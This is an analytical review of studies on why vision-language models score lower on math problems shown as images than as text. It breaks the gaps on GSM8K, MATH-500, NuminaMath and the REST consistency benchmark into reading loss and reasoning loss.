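kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree on 20 percent of errors by chance, a kappa of 0.57 means that they agree on 0.20 + 0.57 × 0.80 = 66 percent, and a kappa of 0.69 means 75 percent. A second annotator would therefore label between a quarter and a third of the errors differently. That level of agreement is respectable for this kind of task, and random disagreement tends to obscure a difference between text and image modes more than to create one. But high agreement would not make up for the missing category, because two annotators who follow the rule about numbers will both label 12 a calculation error without learning why the model wrote it.

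The evidence against misreading has to come from other results. For Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, it is the absence of a reading loss. Across all the models and benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.24 between the word error rate of the transcripts and accuracy, which corresponds to about 6 percent of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty for reasons unrelated to reading, and that alone would keep the correlation low. Word error rate also counts a misspelt name as heavily as a wrong digit. Sun and colleagues similarly note that errors in a few critical places, such as operators and variable names, may matter more than the overall rate.

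### From "reading errors" to a reluctance to reason

Sun and colleagues have explained their error counts in two ways. In the abstract of the first version, from March 2026, they called calculation and format failures "reading errors". In the abstract of version 3, they attribute the gap to a reluctance to reason and deny that a failure of perception causes it. The title, *Reading, Not Thinking*, fits both explanations, since it can mean that the problem lies in reading rather than thinking, or that the models read without thinking.

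Such a reversal is possible because the categories describe only the visible mistake in a reply. A calculation error can come from misreading a digit, from reluctance to write out the steps, or from adding wrongly with all the steps written out. Format errors are even harder to attribute to reading or reluctance. In image mode the instruction about the tags is inside the picture, so a model that leaves out the tags may have overlooked the instruction or read it and ignored it. Comparing format errors between the two image modes could test this, since a model can't misread an instruction that it receives as typed text.

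*TIGER*, a 2026 paper on training models with rendered problems, offers another explanation, that models perceive the image correctly but fail to pass its content to the internal mechanisms they use to reason about text. Writing out the steps should let a reluctant model do as well from images as from text, but a model with the fault described in *TIGER* could still do worse from images. The 32-character replies are compatible with both explanations because they contain no reasoning to examine.

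Sun and colleagues write in presenting the classification that their findings "establish" reluctance to reason as the main driver of the gap. Their discussion of limitations is fairer, conceding that their causal evidence is incomplete. They also advise users to ask explicitly for step-by-step reasoning when a problem is in an image, but their GSM8K prompt never asked for it, so the classification can't show how much it would help. A better test is to ask for step-by-step reasoning in both modes and see whether a gap remains. Lau and colleagues did this with the competition problems of MATH-500, where replies to images were as long as replies to text.

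## Competition mathematics: the gap when models are told to work step by step

When Lau and colleagues told models to work step by step, the gaps on competition problems were much smaller than the largest ones on GSM8K, but they did not disappear. Four small models scored an average of 7.2 points lower on images than on text, although they did about as well from their own transcripts of the images as from the original text.

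### Setup and scores

MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. One is to count the pairs of integers (a, b) that satisfy |a + bi| ≤ 5, and another is to find the domain of a function with one logarithm inside another. Misreading the image is a more serious risk here than on GSM8K, because one wrong exponent or sign can change the problem.

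The models received a typed instruction to reason first and then put the final answer in a LaTeX box, where a program could find it. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, the temperature was 0.1, and each score is the mean of three runs. The models were InternVL3.5-1B, with about a billion parameters, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B had the largest gap on GSM8K when the whole problem was in the image.

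| Model | Text | Transcribed | Image | Text–image gap | Reading loss | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.07 | 44.73 | 37.27 | 7.80 | 0.34 | 7.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.87 | 52.93 | 39.93 | 10.94 | −2.06 | 13.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.80 | 64.80 | 58.27 | 5.53 | −1.00 | 6.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.53 | 76.40 | 70.87 | 4.66 | −0.87 | 5.53 |

The gap averages 7.2 points across the four models, made up of a reading loss of −0.9 and a residual loss of 8.1. Copying the problem out therefore did not lower these models' scores overall. Only InternVL3.5-1B had a positive reading loss, and it was a third of a point, or one or two problems.

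The scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of at most 1.1 points, but this only measures how much a model's replies change between attempts at the same 500 problems. A different set of 500 would move a score of 70 percent by about 2 points in either direction, so Qwen3-VL-8B's gap of 4.66 points would not be very convincing alone. It is more convincing because all four models scored lower on images, both in this rendering and in three others.

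Qwen2.5-VL-7B solves 64 percent of these problems when they are given as text, although they are much harder than those in GSM8K. This also confirms that its text score of 19 percent on GSM8K, in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, didn't reflect its arithmetic ability. Here, where the text score is believable, the model scores 5.5 points lower on images.

### Equally long answers, but a gap all the same

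The average reply was about as long for images as for text:

| Model | Tokens per reply, text | Tokens per reply, image |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 706.9 | 689.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 547.9 | 518.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 608.0 | 579.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 948.5 | 985.4 |

Three models wrote 2 to 5 percent less when the problems were shown as images, and Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 4 percent more. Such small differences are a poor explanation for the accuracy gap, especially since Qwen3-VL-8B also lost accuracy.

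Qwen3-VL-8B gives the clearest contrast with GSM8K because both groups tested it. In Sun and colleagues' tests, its replies to images averaged 32 characters, and its gap on GSM8K with a typed instruction was 54 points. With the step-by-step prompt on MATH-500, it wrote nearly a thousand tokens and its gap was under 5 points. The prompt is the most likely reason for the difference, which would mean that shortened reasoning caused most of this model's gap on GSM8K. But the problems, reply limit and scoring also differed. Running GSM8K again with the MATH-500 prompt would be an easy way to settle the question.

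Unfinished replies could account for part of Qwen3-VL-8B's gap. Its replies vary so much in length that some probably reached the 2,048-token limit, and a reply that stops there may have no boxed answer to score. If 18 more replies had each run on for an extra thousand tokens in image mode, the model's average would have risen by 36 tokens, roughly the increase in the table. Unfinished replies are unlikely to explain the gaps for the other three models, which wrote slightly less from images.

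In the tests by Ge, Kimi-K3 wrote about twice as much from images as from text, and it too had a residual loss. In a subset of those runs, it scored 94.79 percent from text, 94.66 percent from its own transcripts and 92.41 percent from images, a reading loss of 0.13 points and a residual loss of 2.25 points. So a residual loss can appear whether replies to images are much shorter than replies to text, equally long or much longer.

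### Why "92 percent of errors follow correct transcription" says little about the gap

For each problem, Lau and colleagues also checked whether the model had transcribed the text correctly and whether it had answered the image version correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 133 (92.36 percent) of the 144 problems it answered wrong. They cite this figure as evidence that perception is not the cause.

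The share of wrong answers that follow a correct transcription would be high almost regardless of the cause, because Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 484 of the 500 problems (96.8 percent) correctly. If transcription had no bearing on whether an answer was right, the share would be about 96.8 percent. The actual share is lower, so the model answers wrongly somewhat more often after a faulty transcription than after a correct one.

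Many of the 133 errors also have nothing to do with images. The model fails on 24.5 percent of the problems when it gets them as text, so it would probably have missed well over a hundred of the 484 anyway. The 92 percent is a share of all its errors on images, not of the gap between images and text.

Error rates are more informative:

| Model | Wrong after correct transcription | Wrong after faulty transcription | Wrong in text mode, all problems |
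|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 267 of 450 (59.3%) | 43 of 50 (86.0%) | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 275 of 466 (59.0%) | 25 of 34 (73.5%) | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 200 of 488 (41.0%) | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 133 of 484 (27.5%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) | 24.5% |

Qwen3-VL-8B gets 27.5 percent of the correctly transcribed problems wrong and 68.8 percent of the others. Its error rate after correct transcription is 3.0 percentage points higher than its error rate on text. The difference is 4.4 points for InternVL3.5-1B, 9.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 4.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These differences support the conclusion of Lau and colleagues, because the models do worse from images even on problems they can transcribe. They may be slight underestimates, since problems that are easy to transcribe are probably also a little easier to solve.

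Misreading probably explains less than a third of Qwen3-VL-8B's gap. At its text-mode error rate, the model would miss about 118 of the 484 problems it transcribed correctly and 4 of the other 16. From images, it missed 133 and 11, which is 15 and 7 more. Those 7 extra misses make up about a third of the gap, but attributing them all to misreading assumes that the 16 problems are no harder than the rest. The transcript scores suggest that they are harder. If faulty copying had lost the model 7 problems, it should score about 1.4 points lower from its transcripts than from the original text, but it scores 0.9 points higher. Several of the 16 probably have long or crowded formulas that make them hard in either form.

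### What goes wrong in the written solutions

The replies to MATH-500 contain full solutions, so a reader can see where they fail. Lau and colleagues print six pairs in which a model solved a problem from text and missed it from the image. One asks which power of 4 equals 8 and wants the answer as a common fraction. Given the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B proceeded as follows:

1. It wrote both numbers as powers of 2, with 8 = 2³ and 4 = 2².
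2. It looked for a number n such that (2²)ⁿ = 2³, which gives 2²ⁿ = 2³.
3. It set the exponents equal, 2n = 3, and found n = 3/2.
4. It gave 4^(3/2) as its final answer.

The correct answer is 3/2, which the model found in the third step. In the image version, it read the problem and did the algebra correctly, but it reported the power, which is another way of writing 8, instead of the exponent the problem asked for. When given the problem as text, it took the same steps and boxed 3/2.

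In another pair, Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what number to multiply 10 by. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly worked out 10 × 3/2 = 15 in both modes. From text it answered 3/2, but from the image it answered 15, again despite having the right number in its working. Lau and colleagues present both errors as failures of reasoning. In a broad sense they are, but the model seems to have lost track of what the question asked for, which is a narrower fault than being unable to do the mathematics from an image.

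Other pairs of responses contain mathematical mistakes. When asked to count the integer pairs (a, b) with |a + bi| ≤ 5, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly restated the condition as a² + b² ≤ 25 in both modes. Given the text, it then worked out the limit on b² for most values of a and reached the correct total of 81. Given the image, it listed the ranges of b without working out those limits, got several of them wrong and arrived at 63. On the function with nested logarithms, the same model wrote a long reply to the image, with test values, but never checked where the denominator is zero, so it missed that x = 12 must be excluded.

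These two solutions suggest that replies can be missing steps even when average lengths are equal. A reply may contain several hundred tokens of restating and double-checking and still omit the one calculation that matters. If this is common, something like shortened reasoning also occurs in long answers, and counting tokens won't detect it. The six pairs were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common this is or how often only the form of the final answer is wrong. Checking a random sample of the problems that a model solves from text but misses from the image would show both.

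### Temperature, colours and image shape

Lau and colleagues repeated the comparison at temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0, and every model had a gap throughout the range. They also drew the problems on square images, in white on black, and both ways at once. The text–image gap in points was:

| Rendering | InternVL3.5-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black on white | 7.80 | 10.94 | 5.53 | 4.66 |
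| White on black | 10.54 | 11.27 | 5.87 | 5.33 |
| Square, black on white | 12.60 | 15.80 | 7.87 | 6.93 |
| Square, white on black | 7.34 | 9.94 | 8.20 | 13.13 |

The gap appears in all sixteen cases, so it isn't limited to one drawing style. The style affects the size of the gap, but the effect varies between models. On square images, switching to white letters reduced the gap for the two smallest models but nearly doubled it for Qwen3-VL-8B.

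Square images made transcription harder. InternVL3.5-1B transcribed 90 percent of the original images correctly but 85 percent of the square ones, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy fell from 93 to 87 percent. Reading loss rose as a result, but for black-on-white squares it averaged only 1.2 points, compared with an average gap of 10.8 points.

On square images, Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 92.5 percent of the problems correctly in each colour scheme, but it solved 68.6 percent of the black-on-white problems and only 62.4 percent of the white-on-black ones. Transcription accuracy is therefore not a reliable measure of how well a model can solve problems shown as images.

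### Adding the typed text, or asking for a description first

Two simple remedies might help. The user can supply the typed problem along with the image, or tell the model to describe the image in detail before solving. Lau and colleagues tried both. On the original black-on-white images, the scores were:

| Model | Text only | Image only | Image and typed problem | Image, "describe first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
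| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.07 | 37.27 | 43.20 | 37.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.87 | 39.93 | 43.27 | 52.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.80 | 58.27 | 61.73 | 57.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.53 | 70.87 | 73.07 | 71.16 |

All four models scored higher when given both the image and the text than with the image alone, but lower than with the text alone. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the drop from text alone was 7.6 points. This is odd, because the typed problem contains everything the model needs. The image may distract the model, or the prompt may be at fault, since it introduces the typed problem as a "description of the given image".

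The instruction to describe first closed the gap for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, raising its score by 12 points to slightly above its text score. It changed the other three models' scores by less than half a point. In the other renderings, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score by 7 to 13 points, to just below its text score, and InternVL3.5-1B's by 2 to 7 points. The two larger models gained almost nothing in any rendering and sometimes lost a point or more.

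A similar prompt removed GPT-4V's gap on GSM8K in 2023, so the remedy works for some models. The larger models here may already restate the problem at the start of a step-by-step solution, as Qwen3-VL-8B did with the nested logarithms. If so, a description would add little. Nobody has checked how often they do this.

The exact words a model writes before answering may matter more than how many it writes. Shi tested several kinds of preliminary writing with Qwen3-VL-8B on 180 questions about passages shown as images. The model answered 53.9 percent correctly when it replied directly, 58.9 percent when it first transcribed the passage in the same reply, and 61.1 percent when its transcript was added to the prompt. Starting the reply with an equally long run of dots gave 51.7 percent, so extra tokens alone did not help. On the questions whose answers the model had recognised, reasoning freely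 before answering raised accuracy by only 3.0 points, which could be chance, while transcribing first raised it by 7.6 points.

Shi therefore disagrees with Sun and colleagues about the cause, and attributes the loss to evidence the model has not put into words. The MATH-500 solutions only partly fit this explanation. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote out the condition on a and b correctly in its reply and still miscounted.

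Descriptions can also lower scores when an image contains more than text. *Can Reasoning and Image Description Enhance Yes/No Visual Mathematical Understanding?* (2026) had models describe mathematical images and then answer yes/no questions about them. With step-by-step prompts, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 81.66 to 75.44 percent when it received its own description along with the image. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3.5-9B scored higher with the description, so the effect again depends on the model. The paper suggests that descriptions may introduce false details that mislead the later reasoning. Exact transcription of rendered text largely avoids this risk.

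For a user with a picture of a word problem, the two-pass method is the safest of these options. In all four renderings, every model scored higher from its own transcript than directly from the image, usually by 5 points or more. The method requires a second query and works only if all the relevant information in the picture is text.

### Larger and newer models

Three more capable models also lost some accuracy on the images:

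| Model | Text | Image | Text–image gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 2.1 |

These gaps are 10 to 14 problems out of 500. Each is only about one and a half to two times the standard error that two independent sets of 500 problems would give. But both modes used the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise, and all three models' scores fell, so the drop is probably real. Still, a dozen misread formulas or misplaced final answers could account for it. Lau and colleagues give no transcript scores for these models, so the gaps can't be split into reading loss and residual loss.

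The absolute gap is about a third of the average for the four small models, but it looks larger relative to the errors that remain. Qwen3.6-27B misses 3.0 percent of the problems as text and 5.8 percent as images, so its error rate nearly doubles, while Qwen3-VL-8B's rises by only about a fifth. With text scores this close to 100, MATH-500 is also too easy to test how well these models handle images when the problems are hard for them, and their gaps are wider on graduate-level science questions.

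## Typeset formulas: where misreading explains more of the loss

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did as well from its own transcripts as from the original text. In January 2026, the developers of VisTIRA, a method that trains vision-language models to solve problems in images with the help of Python code, tested it on typed and typeset versions of 5,000 other problems. These came from NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems with written solutions. The model scored 5.4 points lower from transcripts than from the original text, the same drop as from images. This suggests that misreading matters more when a problem is full of formulas, but a different model made these transcripts, which weakens the evidence considerably.

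### The scores and the split

A language model rewrote each problem as a LaTeX document, which software compiled into an image with typeset fractions, roots and exponents. In text mode, the tested models received the original problem. DeepSeek-OCR, a model built to copy text out of images, transcribed the images, and the tested models received the transcripts either alone or with the images.

| What the model receives | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-5 |
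|---|---|---|
| Typed problem | 64.19 | 79.94 |
| Image | 58.77 | 73.94 |
| Transcript only | 58.80 | 77.49 |
| Image and transcript | 63.89 | 76.37 |
| Image with added noise | 59.26 | 72.65 |
| Image, after VisTIRA training | 60.97 | – |

The gap splits into reading loss and residual loss as follows:

Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 5.42 = (64.19 − 58.80) + (58.80 − 58.77) = 5.39 + 0.03

GPT-5: 6.00 = (79.94 − 77.49) + (77.49 − 73.94) = 2.45 + 3.55

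By this calculation, transcription accounts for nearly all of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's loss and about two fifths of GPT-5's. The developers write that both models do better from transcripts than from images, but for Qwen2.5-VL-7B the difference is one or two problems in 5,000.

### How one misread exponent changes the problem

Horn and Keuper (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* that formulas are easy to miscopy because the position of a symbol affects its meaning. For example, the invented equation 2ˣ⁺¹ = 16 gives x + 1 = 4, so x = 3. A model that reads the "+ 1" as outside the exponent gets 2ˣ + 1 = 16 instead. It then solves this equation correctly, finding that 2ˣ = 15 and x is about 3.91, but the answer to the original problem is wrong. Similarly, if a model reads a fraction bar as too short, (x + 6)/2 = 5, which gives x = 4, becomes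 x + 6/2 = 5, which gives x = 2.

Missing symbols are just as harmful. *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) describes OCR programs that copy the length x+1 from a diagram as x1, so the solver works on a different problem. *Tracing Mathematical Proficiency Through Problem-Solving Processes* (2025) checked 100 transcripts of students' handwritten mathematics and found 15 with major errors, such as missing operators, collapsed fractions or omitted lines. Typeset formulas are easier to read than handwriting, so the share is probably lower for NuminaMath.

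A model can often guess a blurred word from the rest of the sentence, but it can seldom tell from the rest of a problem whether a blurred exponent is 2 or 3. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how much DeepSeek-OCR depends on such guesses by giving it pages of random letters. With 256 visual tokens per page, its precision fell from 97.9 percent on ordinary text to 61.7 percent on the random letters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 51 points on the same kind of test, while PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional character-recognition program that relies little on language, lost only 5. These drops overstate the risk for formulas, which are more predictable than random letters, but they show why a model that copies prose well may still copy formulas badly.

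Formula-copying scores also vary widely with the material. *DocTron-Formula* (2025) scores a copied formula by comparing its characters with those in the original. On this measure, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.97 out of 1 on its best set of formulas and 0.20 on its worst. Horn and Keuper found that the measure sometimes gives full marks to a formula with an error as serious as a misplaced superscript or subscript. They also found that its correlation with human ratings was only 0.34, compared with 0.78 for ratings by a language model.

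*Simple Vision-Language Math Reasoning via Rendered Text* (Skripkin, Goncharova and Kuznetsov, 2025) suggests that small perception errors compound over several steps. Its model's accuracy on a visual mathematics benchmark fell from 69.1 percent on one-step problems to 50.3 percent on three-step problems. But longer solutions also leave more room for other mistakes, so a similar drop would be likely even if the model read every problem perfectly.

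### Whose mistakes are in the transcripts?

In this experiment, the reading loss depends on how well DeepSeek-OCR, rather than the tested model, copies the formulas. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B or GPT-5 misreads a formula in the image, its image score falls but its transcript score does not, so the error counts toward the residual loss. The split therefore doesn't separate reading from reasoning the way it does when a model makes its own transcripts. Some or all of GPT-5's residual loss of 3.55 points could come from misreading formulas that DeepSeek-OCR copied correctly.

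The score for image and transcript together is also evidence against the idea that Qwen2.5-VL-7B can't read the formulas. It solved about 250 more problems with both than with the transcript alone, so the images must have supplied something the transcripts lacked. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had misread the same formulas as DeepSeek-OCR, adding the image would have helped little. Its scores with the image alone and the transcript alone are almost equal, but this is probably a coincidence, with the model failing on different problems in each condition.

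DeepSeek-OCR's transcripts also did much less harm to GPT-5 than to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If copying errors had made a fixed share of the problems unsolvable, GPT-5 would have lost more points, because it solved more of the problems when given the original text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 8.4 percent of its text score. The same percentage of GPT-5's text score would be 6.7 points, but GPT-5 lost only 2.45. It may have repaired some of the faulty transcripts, for instance by noticing that a miscopied equation led to none of the answer choices.

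DeepSeek-OCR could probably handle the length of the problems. Wei, Sun and Li (2025) report in *DeepSeek-OCR* a precision of 97 percent when the text has fewer than ten times as many tokens as the image. The model uses at least 64 visual tokens, and many of the NuminaMath problems are shorter than 100 text tokens. Misread notation and the rewriting of the problems before they were turned into images are more likely sources of errors.

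Any change the language model made while writing the LaTeX document would appear in both the image and the transcript but not in the original text, so it would count as reading loss even without any misreading. It could also make the stored answer wrong for the new version. The prompt forbade changes to the content, but language models don't always copy mathematics faithfully. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini corrected a student's mathematics while transcribing it. An instruction not to correct errors stopped this in repeated runs, but the paper warns that it can't be ruled out entirely.

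Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a similar gap but no reading loss in the MATH-500 tests by Lau and colleagues, where it made its own transcripts. Much of its 5.39-point reading loss on NuminaMath therefore probably comes from DeepSeek-OCR's errors or from the rewriting. Misreading may still lower scores more on NuminaMath than on MATH-500, because NuminaMath's formulas could be harder to copy. The simplest test would be to compare both models' own transcripts of the NuminaMath images with the LaTeX source.

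### Longer problems and noisy images

The VisTIRA paper also examines which problems a transcript helps with. In a random sample of 300, the problems that Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved both with and without the transcript averaged 61 tokens. Those it solved only when it had the transcript as well as the image averaged 87 tokens. The second group was 42 percent longer in tokens but only 31 percent longer in characters, which is consistent with it containing more notation, since formulas usually break into shorter tokens than prose does. The paper concludes that smaller models have trouble with dense, detailed problems in images.

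That is plausible, but longer problems are often harder in any form. A model is also less consistent on hard problems and may solve one on the first attempt but miss it on the next. Some long problems would therefore end up in the "solved only with the transcript" group by luck, raising the group's average problem length even if transcripts made no difference. Counting the problems that the model solved only *without* the transcript, and measuring their length, would show how much of the difference is due to luck.

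For the noisy-image test, the developers applied random combinations of blur, grain, uneven brightness, compression artefacts, paper tint and slight rotation, at the middle of three strengths. GPT-5 lost another 1.29 points, widening its gap to 7.29. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 0.49 points, well within chance. The developers suggest that it already fails on layout and formulas so often that noise adds no further errors. A simpler explanation is that this much noise didn't make the symbols noticeably harder for it to recognise. If so, barely legible characters are unlikely to be the main cause of its losses on clean images, although it could still misjudge which symbols belong in an exponent or under a fraction bar. The noise also didn't change the font or letter size, and both can affect scores.

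### Is the gap larger in smaller models?

According to the developers, the gap shrinks as models get larger. In percentage points, their main comparison shows the reverse: GPT-5's gap is 6.00 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's is 5.42. The difference of 0.58 points is small enough to be chance. They also tested two smaller models from the newer Qwen3-VL family on 814 of the problems:

| Model | Text | Image | Gap in points | Share of text score lost | Increase in wrong answers |
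|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 86.46 | 84.26 | 2.20 | 2.5% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 90.66 | 89.59 | 1.07 | 1.2% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.19 | 58.77 | 5.42 | 8.4% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 79.94 | 73.94 | 6.00 | 7.5% | 30% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses a slightly larger share of its text score than GPT-5. But switching to images increases GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 15 percent, so which model loses more depends on the measure. The two smallest models have the smallest gaps in points, which also contradicts the claim, though with 814 problems both gaps could be due to chance.

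The text scores in this table are also suspicious. A model with 2 billion parameters beats GPT-5 by 6.5 points, which is hard to believe if the 814 problems are a random sample of the same set, as the developers say. Either the sample was easier or the scoring missed some of GPT-5's right answers, so comparisons between the Qwen3-VL models and GPT-5 are unreliable.

### What Python adds, and what it can't repair

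A model trained with VisTIRA solves a problem in four steps:

1. It looks at the image and reasons briefly in words.
2. It writes a Python function that contains the problem's numbers and formulas.
3. A program runs the function and returns the output.
4. The model gives the output as its final answer, after adjusting the form if necessary.

The developers had GPT-4o write solutions of this kind for about 303,000 real homework images from the SnapAsk collection. They kept the 147,948 solutions in which the code and the written reasoning gave the same answer, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them.

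The model's score rose from 58.77 to 60.97 percent on the NuminaMath images and from 32.53 to 37.96 percent on 5,000 SnapAsk images held out of training. As a control, the developers trained another copy on the same problems with written solutions but no code. That copy scored 58.10 percent on NuminaMath and 34.18 percent on SnapAsk, so most of the improvement came from using Python rather than practice on homework problems.

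The trained model's image score is still 3.22 points below the untrained model's text score, but this difference doesn't measure the text–image gap because the scores come from different models. Python also helps with typed problems, and if the training raised the text score as much as the image score, the gap would not have changed.

One of the developers' examples shows the kind of mistake that code can prevent. The problem asks how many positive multiples of 1001² have the form 10ʲ − 10ⁱ, where i and j are even and 1 ≤ i < j ≤ 99. The answer is 0, because j − i would have to be at least 6,006. The untrained model answered 47. It had read the exponent correctly, since it factored 1001² as 7² × 11² × 13², but then counted every even difference from 6 to 98 as a solution. The trained model wrote a program that tried every allowed pair and found none that worked.

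If the trained model had missed the exponent and read 1001² as 1001, the same program would have returned 376, because any difference divisible by 6 works for 1001. Python would have counted those pairs without error, since it receives only the code, not the image. Checking the code against the written reasoning wouldn't catch the mistake either. If GPT-4o misread a homework image, its reasoning and code could give the same wrong answer, and the example would remain in the training data.

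## Fifteen models asked the same question in different forms: do the answers agree?

A model that scores the same on the text and image versions of a test may still solve different problems in each. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 15 vision-language models each question as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, and counted how often all three answers matched. GPT-5-mini's answers matched on 90.7 percent of the questions and Deepseek-Tiny's on 6.6 percent. Misread text explains very little of the disagreement, but the prompts may explain some of the lowest match rates.

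### Two scores, worked on five questions

The benchmark is called REST, for Render-Equivalence Stress Tests. Its main score is the Render-Equivalence Rate (RER), and a second score, the Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR), takes account of which answers are right:

RER = questions with the same answer in all three forms / all questions

CFR = questions answered correctly in one or two forms / questions answered correctly in at least one form

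A perfectly consistent model has an RER of 100 percent and a CFR of 0. Here are five invented questions:

| Question | Right answer | Text | Mixed | Image | Same answer? | Forms answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | No | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | No | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 35 | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 10 | No | 0 |

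The answers match on questions 1 and 4, so RER is 2/5, or 40 percent. The model answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly at least once but gets 2 and 3 wrong in at least one form, so CFR is 2/3, or 67 percent. CFR excludes questions 4 and 5 because the model never answers them correctly.

Accuracy is 40 percent in every form, so the text–image gap is zero. This gap does not reflect the disagreement between forms because the model solves question 2 only with typed text in the prompt and question 3 only from the image, and the two cancel out. Question 4 raises RER even though the model is wrong every time.

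Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 72 of 150 equation puzzles from text and 73 from images, but only 37 in all three forms. It solved another 33 in exactly two forms and 37 in just one. A model can also be consistent by getting the same problems wrong in every form. *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a similar consistency score on GPT-4V, with two forms instead of three. On 50 mathematical reasoning problems, GPT-4V was right 40 percent of the time from text and 36 percent from images, but its consistency was 92 percent, or 46 problems. It was right in both forms on at most 18 of those 46, so it was wrong in both on at least 28.

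### Four sets of plain questions

REST draws on three existing benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. To avoid difficult transcription, van Sprang and colleagues left out questions with LaTeX code or more than 800 characters. The results therefore provide little evidence about the dense formulas that cause the most trouble for transcription. They rendered the remaining questions in black DejaVu Sans, a plain typeface, on a white background at 200 dots per inch.

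The fourth set, SOEBENCH, is new, so no model can have memorised its answers. It has 150 puzzles in which three to five letters stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9. A clue might be 2A + B = 15, and the model has to find the value of a final expression such as 3B − A + 2C.

The mixed form gives part of each question as text and the rest as an image. In multiple-choice questions, the answer options are typed. In GSM-Symbolic and SOEBENCH, the final question is typed and the information needed to answer it is in the image. When van Sprang and colleagues swapped the typed and image parts for four models, the three open models usually did worse and GPT-5-mini did slightly better, so the mixed form isn't a neutral midpoint between text and image.

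The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning for every form of the question. The temperature was 0, and replies could run to 1,024 tokens, or 2,048 for SOEBENCH. In a separate query, each model transcribed the text in each image.

### Results, with and without the misread questions

These are averages over the four sets. The second column of figures includes only questions whose letters and digits the model copied perfectly:

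| Model | RER, all questions | RER, copied perfectly | CFR, copied perfectly | Share copied perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-Tiny | 6.5 | 6.6 | 98.0 | 70.3 |
| Phi-4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 94.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.3 | 53.9 | 42.3 | 83.5 |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash Lite | 54.1 | 54.3 | 40.3 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 31.7 | 98.8 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.1 | 78.4 | 19.6 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.5 | 84.7 | 13.6 | 97.5 |
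| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 90.7 | 8.7 | 99.0 |

Size alone doesn't remove the disagreement. InternVL3-78B scored 80.8, only 2.4 points above the 14-billion-parameter version, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored a point below the 32-billion-parameter version.

Leaving out the misread questions raises RER by at most 1.6 points, the increase for Gemma-3-4B. Most models copied nearly every image perfectly, so few questions were left out, and misreading can explain only a small share of the disagreements. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave differing answers to 35.7 percent of the questions and miscopied 1.2 percent. Even if every miscopied question led to a disagreement, the disagreements on the other 34.5 percent of questions would need another cause.

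The check ignores punctuation and operators, so a plus sign copied as a minus would pass. Van Sprang and colleagues report that the consistency scores didn't change when they included mathematical symbols. Like transcribe-then-solve, the check can't detect misreading that happens only during solving. The paper also gives no reply lengths, so it's unclear whether the models followed the instruction to reason step by step.

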